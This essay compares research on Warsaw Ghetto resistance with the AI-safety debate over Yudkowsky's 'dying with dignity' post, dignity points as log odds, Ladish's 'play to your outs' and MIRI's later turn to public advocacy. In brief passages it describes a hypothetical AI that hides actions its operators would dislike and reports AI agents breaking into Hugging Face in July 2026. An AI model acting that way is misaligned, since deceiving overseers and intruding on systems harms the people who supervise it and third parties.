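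The archive probably also helped the fighters. Its secretaries supplied the underground press with information. Its members interviewed Winer and men who had escaped from Treblinka, and so learned early and in detail that deportation meant death. Yad Vashem's *The Warsaw Ghetto After the Great Deportation* describes how the people left in the ghetto came to distrust every German promise and decided to disobey orders. They would have learned the truth eventually without Oyneg Shabes, because their families had vanished and the trains came back too soon. But anyone trying to persuade sceptics to fight would have wanted the proof that the archive collected.

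The complaint about neglecting escape applies more to the fighters than to the archivists. Yitzhak Zuckerman, one of the fighters' leaders, said after the war that they had prepared no refuges outside the ghetto because they expected no one to survive the uprising, and that they had regarded even thinking of flight as "a human weakness". When some of them survived the first weeks, their comrades had to improvise a way out through the sewers. The archivist Ringelblum had already moved his wife and son to a hiding place.

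### Three lines in history

Others combined recording and resistance more completely. Mordechai Tenenbaum, a member of Dror who had helped found the Jewish Fighting Organization in Warsaw, moved to Białystok in late 1942. He set up a secret archive there, modelled on Oyneg Shabes, and in August 1943 he led the ghetto's revolt, in which he died. Zalman Gradowski, who buried his manuscripts at Birkenau, helped organise the Sonderkommando revolt of October 1944 and was killed that day. These are only two people, and unusual ones, but they show that someone could write at length for posterity and still be willing to fight.

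In December 1942, Jewish fighters in Kraków attacked a café full of Germans. Aharon Liebeskind, one of their leaders, said they were fighting for three lines in history. He evidently had a reader in mind, as Graber did when he packed the tin boxes, but Liebeskind depended on somebody else to write the lines.

The fate of the Jewish Military Union in Warsaw shows how much that could matter. Nobody who fought in its main battle, at Muranowski Square, survived. Lehnstaedt says that very little about the Union is certain and that members of the other group, the Jewish Fighting Organization, dominated the memory of the uprising in Israel. He says the Union's political heirs eventually invented a commander. Zuckerman and two other leaders of the Jewish Fighting Organization took more care to record their own dead. In the summer of 1943, in a shared hideout, they wrote down the names of 222 fighters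 from memory.

### Einwohner's three ghettos

The sociologist Rachel Einwohner has studied more systematically why some Jews took up arms. "Political opportunity" is important in many theories of protest. On this view, people act together when they see an opening, such as a new ally or a split among their rulers, that improves their chances. In *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943* (2003), Einwohner used the uprising as a counterexample, because the fighters knew they had almost no chance of winning.

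Nearly twenty years later, Einwohner's book *Hope and Honor* (2022) compared Warsaw with Vilna and Łódź. She watched about 120 video testimonies by survivors from the USC Shoah Foundation's collection, and also used diaries, memoirs and other writings, some by people who did not survive. Ozacky Stern (2024) notes in a review that Einwohner relied mostly on other scholars for the general history of the three ghettos.

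Einwohner argues that people in each ghetto reached a "critical conclusion" about what the Germans intended, and that this shaped what they did next. In Warsaw, after the mass deportation, activists concluded that they were going to die whatever they did, so fighting offered them an honourable death in place of a humiliating one. In Vilna, the head of the council, Jacob Gens, told people that they would live if they worked, and most of them believed this enough to oppose an uprising. Members of the underground left for the forests to join the partisans. In Łódź, Rumkowski also ran the ghetto around work, and people directed much of their anger at him. There was no armed resistance there.

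With Thomas Maher, Einwohner made a similar comparison that included death camps. *Threat Assessment and Collective-Action Emergence* (2011) compares Warsaw and the camp at Sobibór, where prisoners rebelled, with Łódź and the camp at Bełżec, where they did not. They found mass resistance only where Jews had correctly understood the threat. They divide a threat into five dimensions. Roughly, people ask how bad it is (severity), how soon it will come (temporality), whether it applies to them (applicability), whether anything they do will change it (malleability) and whether to believe the news (credibility).

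### Does the pattern hold?

Three ghettos are very few cases for a theory with so many rival explanations. Bauer lists some of the practical ones, such as having no weapons to fight with or no forests to flee to. Łódź was cut off from the outside world, so even a group there that had lost all hope would still have struggled to get a pistol. Vilna's fighters had dense forests nearby as an alternative, which Warsaw's lacked. Warsaw also had several months between deportations to organise, and its council's authority had collapsed after Czerniaków's suicide.

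Vilna is a useful test because some Jews there were certain very early that the Germans meant to kill them all. The young poet Abba Kovner was one of them, and at the end of 1941 he wrote a manifesto urging Jews not to go "like sheep to the slaughter". This was more than a year before the Warsaw uprising, yet no general revolt followed in Vilna. A small group's certainty was evidently not enough to start one when most of the people around them still hoped to live.

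Family ties may also explain why people fought. *We Knew Our Time Had Come* (2014) uses interviews with Jews from three smaller ghettos in occupied Poland: Piotrków, Tarnów and Lachwa. In all three, people facing extreme danger put most of their effort into protecting those closest to them. Lachwa was the only one where they came to think that their families' survival depended on fighting together, and the only one where they revolted. On this account, people fought because they still hoped to save someone, which differs from Einwohner's explanation of Warsaw.

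Both accounts may be right, because Warsaw's fighters were in an unusual position. According to Russia's Periphery's *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, a summary of some of Einwohner's earlier work, many had already lost most of their relatives and had formed close ties with their comrades instead. The deportations convinced them that they would die, but also killed many of the parents and younger siblings they might have stayed with. It's difficult to tell which change mattered more because they happened together, but Ringelblum's remark about families going to the trains together suggests that the loss of family mattered a good deal.

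The video interviews are also a problem as evidence, because the witnesses gave them half a century later, after hearing many accounts of heroism. Sosnick (2017), in *Holocaust and Heroism*, argues that the surviving leaders of the uprising and the Zionist movement turned the uprising into a myth that served them both. Talk of honour could therefore have become more prominent afterwards, but the survivors did not invent it. Ringelblum, who was dead by March 1944, wrote that the fighters' only concern was to find "the most dignified, honorable death possible".

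Even the fighters may have been less certain of defeat than they sounded. Marek Edelman, another of their commanders, saw Anielewicz on 20 April 1943, the second day of the uprising, and found him changed. Anielewicz used to shout that there was no way out and that they would die for their honour and for history. Edelman later came to think that Anielewicz had kept "some kind of a childlike hope" of victory until the fighting started.

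The most serious difficulty is that the fighters were a small part of the uprising. About 50,000 other people were in the ghetto, and Lehnstaedt argues that it held out for more than three weeks mainly because thousands of them refused to come out. When the Germans told almost 4,000 workers in one area to report for transfer to a labour camp, 28 went. The rest of the ghetto's people hid in more than 600 bunkers, many with stocks of food, guard rotas and people assigned to put out fires. They no longer believed German promises, but the stocks of food show that many still hoped to live rather than die an honourable death.

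Einwohner's finding therefore seems sound for the few hundred people with weapons, but much less so for the ghetto as a whole. Extending it very far would also be risky. Einwohner's publisher mentions prison riots and slave rebellions as possible applications, but people who rebel there may hope to win concessions or escape.

### What kept people from acting

In Warsaw, hundreds of people who expected to die spent months buying weapons, training and digging. That is still strong enough evidence to reject the simple claim that certainty of death paralyses people. Whether it was right to fight without hope of success is a separate question.

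Certainty did paralyse some people. Bauer says that others in the ghettos "lost all hope and went wherever one led them", and that people in other genocides have reacted just as variously. The fighters had comrades they trusted, an organisation that gave them tasks and, eventually, a few guns. A starving refugee alone in a shelter, equally certain of death, had none of these. Oyneg Shabes gave its members at least the comrades and the tasks, which may be part of why they could go on working when they expected to die.

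In the summer of 1942, hope probably did more than recording to keep people in Warsaw from resisting. People with a work card had a reason to keep quiet and see whether it would protect them, and for several weeks it often did. Their hope had some basis. In Łódź, where people went on working, the ghetto lasted more than a year longer than Warsaw's, and some of those still there in the summer of 1944 survived the war. Someone in a Warsaw workshop in July 1942 could not have known that the ghetto there would be destroyed sooner.

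## What does "dying with dignity" mean in AI safety?

The Warsaw fighters in Einwohner's study had concluded that they would die whatever they did, and they found another reason to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended something similar to people working on AI safety in a post on the online forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He thought survival was out of reach, so he suggested helping humanity to die "with slightly more dignity". The post's title presented this as the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he had co-founded.

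Yudkowsky dismissed the field's main hopes. He said that MIRI had not solved the problem and knew it, and that Paul Christiano's schemes were too complicated to work in time. Chris Olah was studying what goes on inside neural networks, but Yudkowsky thought this would at best let somebody at the AI company DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what they could do, nobody would have an answer, and the project would continue, partly because competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world about a year later.

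Anyone who believes this has a problem with motivation. Doubling a near-zero chance of survival leaves it near zero, so someone who cares only about whether humanity survives gets almost nothing for a great deal of work. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary of the post, lists three ways out. People can change their psychology so that tiny chances still motivate them, which is hard. They can change their beliefs and decide that some plan will probably work. Or they can change their goal from survival, which is all or nothing and which Yudkowsky expected humanity to fail at, to improving humanity's odds, as he proposed, so that they can succeed to some degree even if everyone dies.

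### Earlier uses of the phrase

Yudkowsky had been talking about dignity for months. In September 2021 he answered questions from anonymous guests in an online chat, which MIRI published that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can.) When one guest asked what researchers should be working on, he first said he didn't know. He could only suggest preparing for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his gloomy picture would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way. He said the best preparation was probably to try to die with more dignity on the "mainline", the course of events he thought most likely, because this would also leave people better placed to use a miracle if one came.

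Another guest asked what that would look like in practice, and in the conversation that followed, dignity mostly meant being prepared. Yudkowsky suggested that more AI companies might keep their research secret, and that companies with an AGI might agree not to race. National-security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as launching a nuclear war. He wasn't sure any of this was possible, and thought none of it would save anyone without technical progress. He also wanted a place to run large machine-learning projects with a few people he trusted, without publishing the results. He knew of no such place, but thought a world that got its miracle would plausibly need one.

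Elsewhere in the discussions that MIRI published between November 2021 and March 2022, he used "dignity" more as a grade for how competently people fail. He imagined an AI system that begins to avoid actions its operators would notice and dislike, and he expected the operators to be delighted with its good behaviour. In a version with "unrealistic amounts of dignity", they would recognise the danger and back off, and then somebody else would go ahead. He graded mistakes in testing the same way. Training a system on the cases that should have been kept back for testing was undignified. Carrying on after the system failed the test was worse, and never having thought of a test was worse still.

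### How much of the post was a joke?

The 2022 post was dated April Fool's Day, which caused a lot of confusion, and Yudkowsky played on it. The second half of the post answers questions from imagined readers, and the last reader asks whether it is all a joke. "Why, of course!" he answers, and calls it a preview of what he may need to say later if things get desperate. When the reader asks how to decide which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and consider nothing else.

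Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, said in a comment that only the title of Yudkowsky's post and its answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, with no more exaggeration than usual. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, both endorsed the comment. Bensinger explained that the joke in the title was that believing the chances are poor is not a strategy. He said MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and would not make its researchers think in terms of dignity, but much of its research leadership did think humanity's chances were very low. He added that this was not a huge change, since in 2014 Soares had reportedly given only a 5% chance of adequate safeguards.

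He also denied that everyone on the research team was that pessimistic. In a survey he had run in May 2021, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. According to Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), 17 people at MIRI received the survey, so the five who answered may not be typical. The question asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, so someone could give a high figure and still expect humans to survive. The survey does suggest that MIRI researchers were unusually pessimistic, because the median answer among all 44 respondents, from several organisations, was 30%.

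Readers also wondered what Yudkowsky meant by doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%". He can't have meant exactly zero, because doubling zero would change nothing. Bensinger took it to mean a chance so low that it is hard to say how low. He said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were one in a billion.

### The tombstone and the log odds

One of the two things Yudkowsky means by "dignity" in the post is a kind of record. He writes that it would be "a better look on our tombstone" if the managers of the fatal project had been heroically warned and had gone ahead anyway for reasons that seemed sensible. It would look much worse if nobody had tried to produce a warning. He says a person could feel slightly prouder to die as part of a species in which somebody had understood what was happening. Similarly, of MIRI's failure, he thinks it would have been sadder to reach the end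 wondering whether alignment would have been easy if somebody had made a serious attempt.

Yudkowsky is judging how people behaved, and his judgement can be right even if nothing they did had any effect. This is close to what Gustawa Jarecka called "a will to justify one's life". But Jarecka was also writing for readers, while Yudkowsky isn't proposing to bury papers for anyone to find, and no one would be left to visit a tombstone for the whole species.

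In the other meaning, dignity is a quantity, which Yudkowsky says is measured over "humanity's log odds of survival". Under this definition, a heroic warning that management ignores earns no dignity unless it made survival at least slightly more likely. A researcher who fixed a dangerous flaw would earn a lot, even if they never told anyone.

Ladish, objecting to the phrase in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), points out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The first question in Yudkowsky's post asks whether he means something similar, accepting the end and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he replies, and asks how that would increase the log odds of survival. Because he measures dignity by improvement in those odds, people gain a little by fighting a little longer and none by accepting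 death.

He seems to think the two meanings will usually favor the same actions. If people give honest warnings, do serious research and try to coordinate, they will look better on the tombstone and be in a better position if the forecast is wrong. That is plausible for research, but less so for a noble gesture. He also says that anyone who helps humanity die with one extra dignity point personally dies with a hundred, which fits only the tombstone meaning. That number doesn't follow from the definition and is probably meant to encourage people.

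### What is a dignity point worth?

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 20% chance of survival means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the unit of log odds is called a bit, and adding one bit doubles the odds. One dignity point is one bit.

If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and doubling them raises the chance to 2*p*/(1 + *p*). One dignity point therefore raises a 0.1% chance to just under 0.2%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points, and a 50% chance to 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 percentage points. Near zero, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the chance, so Yudkowsky can talk loosely about either. At 50% the difference is large, because doubling the chance would make survival certain.

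On a graph of the chance of survival against the log odds, the line is S-shaped: almost flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and almost flat again at the top. Yudkowsky calls this the logistic success curve. Its slope is *p*(1 − *p*) if the log odds use natural logarithms, and about 0.69 times that per bit. The slope *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so a small push in the middle adds about 250 times as much survival as the same push near the bottom. (For a whole bit the ratio is about 167, because the slope changes along the way.)

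Yudkowsky used the slope of the curve to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when humanity's chances looked more like 50%, and that he is now taking some time partly off. This would make no sense if he cared only about dignity points, because a point counts the same everywhere on the curve. He was evidently still thinking about the actual chance of survival.

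Yudkowsky had drawn a different conclusion from the curve in 2017. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by MIRI, a woman called Amber worries about a company that is building delivery drones with hopeless security. She begs Coral, a security expert, to help raise its chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. Coral answers that effort doesn't add percentage points like that. If the odds are a million to one against, some tactful advice might make them 200,000 to one. That fivefold improvement is worth more than two bits, but it raises the chance only from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. Coral concludes that people sometimes have to give up on what they can't save. By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the same curve to encourage people to keep going. The most obvious difference is that Amber could in principle back another drone company, whereas humanity has nowhere else to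 put its effort.

One good reason to still count in bits is that they add up. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs ten doublings of the odds to get just past 50%, and the first five bring the chance only to about 3%. People who judged the early doublings by the percentage points they added would probably stop before reaching the ones that add the most. Yudkowsky admits that enough dignity points would mean nobody had to die, but he tells readers not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects to contribute a few bits and bad news to outweigh them.

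Bits also make it easier for optimists and pessimists to compare their views. Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the measure for this reason. He imagined a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Christiano's estimate falls by ten times as many percentage points, but both men's estimates of the odds of survival slightly more than double. They can therefore agree that the breakthrough was worth roughly one bit and argue separately about how much remains to be done.

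### When dignity points give the wrong answer

Bits can mislead someone who is unsure how bad the situation is. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that the world is bleak, with a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% confident that it is hopeful, with a 50% chance. She has time for one project. Project A would double the odds of survival if the world is bleak and do nothing if it is hopeful. Project B would multiply the odds by 1.5 if the world is hopeful and do nothing if it is bleak.

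Project A earns one bit with 90% probability, so its expected value is 0.9 bits. Project B earns 0.58 bits with 10% probability, or about 0.06 bits. A looks about fifteen times better if she is counting dignity points. But A raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points in the bleak world, or 0.09 percentage points after weighting by that world's 90% probability. B raises the chance from 50% to 60% in the hopeful world, or one percentage point after weighting by 10%, so she should choose B if she wants humanity to survive.

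The conflict disappears if she takes the weighted average of her survival chances in the two worlds before taking the logarithm. Her overall chance of survival starts at 5.09%, which is 90% of 0.1% plus 10% of 50%.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bits, averaged over the two worlds | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Overall chance of survival afterwards | 5.18% | 6.09% |
| Gain in overall chance, in percentage points | 0.09 | 1.0 |
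| Bits gained, using the overall chance | 0.03 | 0.27 |

Now B also gains more bits. The project that gives the highest overall chance of survival always gives the highest log odds, because log odds rise whenever probability rises.

Averaging bits over possible worlds has another odd result. If the researcher found out which world she was in, her log odds would fall by almost five bits on average, although humanity would be in no more danger. She would lose dignity by learning the truth, which is surely the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

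When a reader raised this sort of problem under the post, Yudkowsky compared dignity points to the way a careful gambler bets only a fraction of their money at a time because they expect to make more bets later. He wrote that people aim for the absolute probability of survival in the long run, and for dignity points in the short run, while that probability is still very low and they can expect more opportunities to raise it. The most sensible reading seems to be that the points are a rule of thumb that helps people keep working, and that the overall chance of survival should take priority when the two conflict.

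### The rules in the questions and answers

Project B is the better choice only if the researcher's 10% estimate for the hopeful world isn't greatly inflated. If the true probability is less than about 1%, Project A adds more to the chance of survival. Hopeful worlds are pleasant to think about, so people easily overestimate their probability, and several of Yudkowsky's rules are meant to prevent this.

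One imagined reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, although the evidence suggests it won't, because otherwise everyone is dead. Yudkowsky calls this stepping out of reality to escape unpleasant thoughts, and he thinks people who do it rarely stop at one convenient assumption. In the 2017 dialogue, Amber proposes to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can't win if it is true, and admits that she does this whenever winning looks unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine somebody doing it once in a lifetime. If someone makes four such assumptions, each independent and with a 10% chance of being true, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that the world they are planning for is the real one.

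Yudkowsky is especially critical of desperate schemes because he expects nearly everything in alignment to go wrong, even more than in building rockets. He says a plan that looks certain to succeed might have a 50% chance, and one that looks 40% likely to work has no chance. He gives no data for these numbers, and anyone who took them literally would have to abandon almost all research in the field. He is more persuasive when he warns that people who answer every objection with "we're doomed otherwise" are likely to do harm, and that they use up money and talent that others could have used to exploit real luck. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept facing the facts until something unexpected went right, and were ready for it.

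He says people shouldn't run through the streets wailing about doom, though they may have a breakdown in their bedroom or with a friend they trust. His practical reason is that public hysteria makes a true belief look like one only unstable people hold, which would make it harder to act if a chance of survival appeared.

He also rules out lying, whether to keep people calm in their last years or to win money and support by exaggerating how much hope there is. If good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate even among themselves. Someone who had hidden the danger would have to undo the deception just when they needed help most. He doesn't think silence is much better. He says he tried for a while to avoid frightening people, but it didn't particularly work. Talking plainly may lead some people to act foolishly, but he expects that in any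 world that survives, people will have talked about the problem.

Some imagined readers keep looking for exceptions. He compares them to people who think caring about consequences means robbing banks to help the poor. Such people count the money the poor receive but forget the chance of getting caught, the damage to their reputation and what happens to a society where people do such things. He advises anyone who doesn't notice these effects unprompted to stop calculating and rely on an ordinary sense of right and wrong. "Dignity" is meant as a shortcut, because people can usually tell, without working out the expected value, that lying or robbing a bank would be undignified.

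Yudkowsky's other argument against breaking moral rules depends on his pessimism. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, meaning that it would be absurd to do something terrible to save the world if the world is going to end anyway. This argument wouldn't deter someone convinced that their particular crime would succeed. Yudkowsky answers that no such crime exists in real life, a factual claim that a desperate person might well dispute. His argument about trust is stronger because it doesn't depend on failure being certain. If humanity has a fair chance, it matters even more that people can believe one another.

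## Is "dying with dignity" a way of giving up?

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so by his definition nobody gains dignity by stopping work. Many readers took the phrase as surrender anyway. In an angry reply to the 2022 post, a user called AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the best course of action was, setting out to help humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. AI_WAIFU didn't dispute the definition or the forecast, but expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth living in and, if humanity did survive, didn't want to remember having had dignity as the goal.

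A definition can't answer this, because someone can understand it and still find the word "die" draining. Yudkowsky proposed the new goal largely to help people stay motivated, and it fails to do that for readers who react as AI_WAIFU did.

Bensinger mostly agreed with both of them and thought each attitude guarded against a different failure. People who refuse to think about losing may lose sight of reality, and people who try to die with more dignity may lose the will to work. He advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them, and said he wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's to everyone doing good work. If he is right, the phrase may demoralise some people and steady others.

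### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish made a more careful version of the complaint in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. For the sake of argument, he accepted that humanity was losing badly and that people should maximise its log odds of survival. He called his own strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and objected only to the name and its association with terminally ill patients. He pictured someone dying with dignity as peaceful and not panicking, but also not fighting to survive.

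His alternative comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which each player draws from a shuffled deck. A player who is far behind does better to work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as though one of them is coming. Their instinct will be to limit the damage and hold on to what they have, but from that position this almost always loses. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one particular card out of forty. They should use everything they have to prepare for that card, because they will lose in the other thirty-nine cases whatever they do.

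Ladish didn't think anyone could just wait for the right card in AI safety. Most of the work would be looking for outs, such as alignment methods that might succeed, very talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between companies. He admitted he didn't know of any himself. He was working on things he thought an out might need and hoping somebody would find one.

Ladish also wanted to keep hope, although Yudkowsky had told readers not to attach it to survival. He says that thinking about how good the future could be helps him get up in the morning, and that he can do this without fooling himself about the odds. He was sure that "dying with dignity" was a bad frame for him, but much less sure that his own phrase would suit people in general.

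### Nobody has seen the whole deck

Several people replied that the card game analogy is misleading, because a Magic player knows what is in the deck. Joe Collman, one of the commenters, suggested that anyone who liked Ladish's phrase should first imagine somebody screaming at them repeatedly that they don't know all their outs. People will play to the outs they can think of, and may wreck others they haven't noticed. Some would count anything that gained more time as an out, and it is easy to think of terrible ways to do that. Collman thought people usually make the dangerous assumption without noticing, because they never ask whether anyone on Earth might eventually find a better approach.

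Another commenter noted that even the best available out may not be worth playing. In a card game any win is better than any loss, but in life a drastic plan does damage whether or not it works. A plan that improves humanity's chances by two percentage points might justify a lot of pain, while one that improves them by 0.02 points might not, but a person whose only aim is to win would go ahead with either.

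The numbers don't quite support this, since 0.02 percentage points of eight billion lives is still 1.6 million lives. The better reason for caution is that nobody can estimate the effect of a desperate plan that precisely, so a plan with an estimated benefit of 0.02 points could easily make things worse.

Ladish answered that crazy or violent plans are mostly stupid and wouldn't work. He was a little annoyed that he had to say so, and compared it to writing about standing up to bullies and having to add that readers shouldn't murder them. One reader objected that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve alignment, so a few people who draw the wrong lesson could outweigh many who draw the right one. Ladish conceded that this was a legitimate concern, but thought that people attracted to such plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as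 an example. That example is not very reassuring, because the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

Yudkowsky's word, "dignity", seems better on this point. Hardly anyone would call a nerve gas attack dignified, and Ladish agreed that the word is better at discouraging unethical acts.

### Choosing between plans that all look hopeless

One commenter defended the phrase as a practical way to choose between research plans. When humanity's chance of survival looks like zero under two plans, asking which is less likely to end in death doesn't help. But people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, and if they keep choosing the more dignified plan, the small improvements might eventually add up. The commenter compared this to programmers tidying their code when they don't know where the bugs are.

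The commenter acknowledged that this depends on people being better at detecting dignity than small changes in the odds. That seems plausible for technical work. Few people could tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.2% chance, but an experienced researcher can usually tell a careful test from a careless one. It is less plausible for unfamiliar kinds of work. In 2022 an alignment researcher might well have found a popular book with celebrity endorsements less dignified than another technical paper, yet MIRI later decided that reaching the public was more promising. The commenter also warned that dignity has to mean acting sanely and caring about the outcome, not avoiding fuss or trying not to look strange.

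Ruby (2025), in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, gives another reason to prefer dignity points. Ruby, a LessWrong user, remembers Yudkowsky saying somewhere that most people can't work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. If so, people who play to their outs, knowing that the out will probably never come, must either lose energy or convince themselves that it is more likely than it is. A plan to gain one dignity point could have a better than 70% chance of working, so they could pursue it wholeheartedly without deceiving themselves. The argument is neat, but the 70% figure comes from a half-remembered remark, not a measurement.

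The two phrases may also suit different moments. One commenter on Ladish's post described going through something like mourning in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The commenter thought this had been important but didn't want to work in that mood every day. Another thought people should face the likelihood of death while very powerful AI is still some way off, because if they start panicking only when it is about to arrive, they may waste an unexpected chance.

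### Predicting defeat and accepting it

The complaint that "dying with dignity" is defeatist can mean that people who use the phrase are predicting defeat, that they are advising others to accept defeat, or that people who hear the phrase try less hard.

Yudkowsky was plainly predicting defeat. He may have been wrong, but predicting defeat isn't the same as deciding to stop. The fighters in Einwohner's study of Warsaw expected to die and still spent months preparing to fight.

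He denied advising anyone to accept defeat, and his definition supports him. Part of the confusion comes from the word "accept", which can refer to a situation or to how a person feels about it. Ruby separates the two. He compares his state of mind to having a loved one with a terminal illness and perhaps a few years left, except that he and everyone else he cares about have it too. This is close to the image that put Ladish off, but Ruby imagines himself as the relative still looking for an experimental treatment.

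Ruby, who had recently become a father, doubts that his daughter will reach adolescence. His approach comes from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which teach people to make room for painful feelings. He insists that he is accepting only his own grief and fear, not the situation, which he wants to change. People who can't bear such feelings are tempted to escape them by believing something more comfortable or never thinking about the danger, and then they do less about it. He thinks people who can tolerate feeling awful are freer to work.

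He goes on to ask how a good person would live in such times, and says it doesn't feel as if such a person would quit now and retire to the countryside. "I am not certain enough for that," he writes. He guesses there is a 3% or 5% chance that things still go well, and the future could be so good that even this chance is worth a great deal. This gives him a practical reason to continue, which would disappear if he became completely certain of doom. But he also expects satisfaction from having lived virtuously, and he admits in a footnote that giving up would feel worse than fighting.

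Ruby suggests easing off. Like Yudkowsky, who took some time partly off, he thinks sacrificing the present makes less sense when the chances are very poor. He wants people to see their families, keep their hobbies and enjoy good meals, and asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand. Neither man considers easing off to be giving up, but someone who took the advice far enough would be hard to distinguish from someone who had given up.

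Yudkowsky's later post, *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), is less gentle. In it he answers people who ask how he copes with the end of the world. He gives three methods and doubts that they will work for anyone else. First, as an author, he finds the character who goes mad as doom approaches a cliché, and he declines to become one. Second, he tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself. Third, he decides to stay sane, partly by never telling himself that a breakdown would be the natural response. He writes that going insane because the world is ending would be "beneath my dignity". Here he means dignity in the ordinary sense of a standard of behaviour that a person holds themselves to, rather than something measured in log odds.

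A commenter replied that staying sane also requires knowing what to do. People who find meaning in leaving a mark on a lasting world, for example, may have no idea how to live if the world won't last. The reply to this comment offered "Stay still, die quietly" as a base plan. It was meant as a minimum that is better than going crazy, and people should replace it as soon as they think of something better, so it isn't the complete surrender it would be if taken alone.

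Someone else in the thread wasn't satisfied and asked Yudkowsky whether he had given up and, if not, what the plan was. The question was reasonable, because his post is about staying level-headed and has little about what to do. His actions that year are a better guide to the answer than the post is.

### What MIRI did next

Early in 2024, MIRI announced that it would probably put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. This was giving up in one sense, since the institute had spent most of its existence on that research, but its aim stayed the same.

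Its staff also began to describe the situation differently. Yudkowsky's 2022 post had treated survival as unattainable. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, August 2025), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares co-wrote, still predicted human extinction if anyone built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. But one of its main points was that governments could avert the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

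Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the next month. The title is a conditional, and they wrote the book to keep the condition from coming true. In a passage quoted on LessWrong's page about the book, *IABIED*, they say they are making their case "in the hope of rallying enough key decision-makers". They were no more optimistic about the technology than before. In a post the same month, MIRI (2025) argued that even if a single international project developed frontier AI under tight controls, and everyone else was banned from doing so, by far the most likely result would be that everyone died.

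The book became a bestseller, and Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked its first anniversary by giving away a thousand electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and wrote that they needed "all hands on deck". The institute had said in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before, and in November 2026 it began a public campaign.

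Soares has made a private decision that does look like giving up. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, has stopped saving for retirement. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. He has evidently stopped planning for his old age but kept working on the problem, and both were already true for years before the 2022 post.

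All this makes it very hard to argue that the people who adopted the phrase were giving up, but it is much weaker evidence of how the phrase affects its readers. MIRI's leaders had already spent much of their working lives on the problem and would probably have carried on under any slogan. A student deciding whether to enter the field in April 2022 had no such commitment.

MIRI may also have become more hopeful before it became more active. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely. Then the public began to understand what ChatGPT implied, and a pause looked more likely than they had expected. MIRI turned to the public after this change, so Ladish could say that it worked harder because it had found an out.

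But Alexander's history also supports Collman. In April 2022, few people would have listed public alarm about a chatbot among humanity's outs. Anyone who bet everything on the outs they could name then, perhaps by doing something that disgraced the whole field, might have ruined this one before it appeared.

By late 2026 some people were playing to quite specific outs, whether or not they used the term. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests that without a slowdown, superintelligence may well arrive by early 2028. In many of the futures Jurkovic considers, avoiding catastrophe would then require pausing AI development, or at least drastically slowing it, within six to twelve months. He sees three promising routes for people without technical skills: pressing AI companies to act without waiting for governments, lobbying California's state government, and lobbying in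 Washington. He recommends the last only if there is a major incident in the next six months, about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Like playing to an out, that route depends on an event that may never happen.

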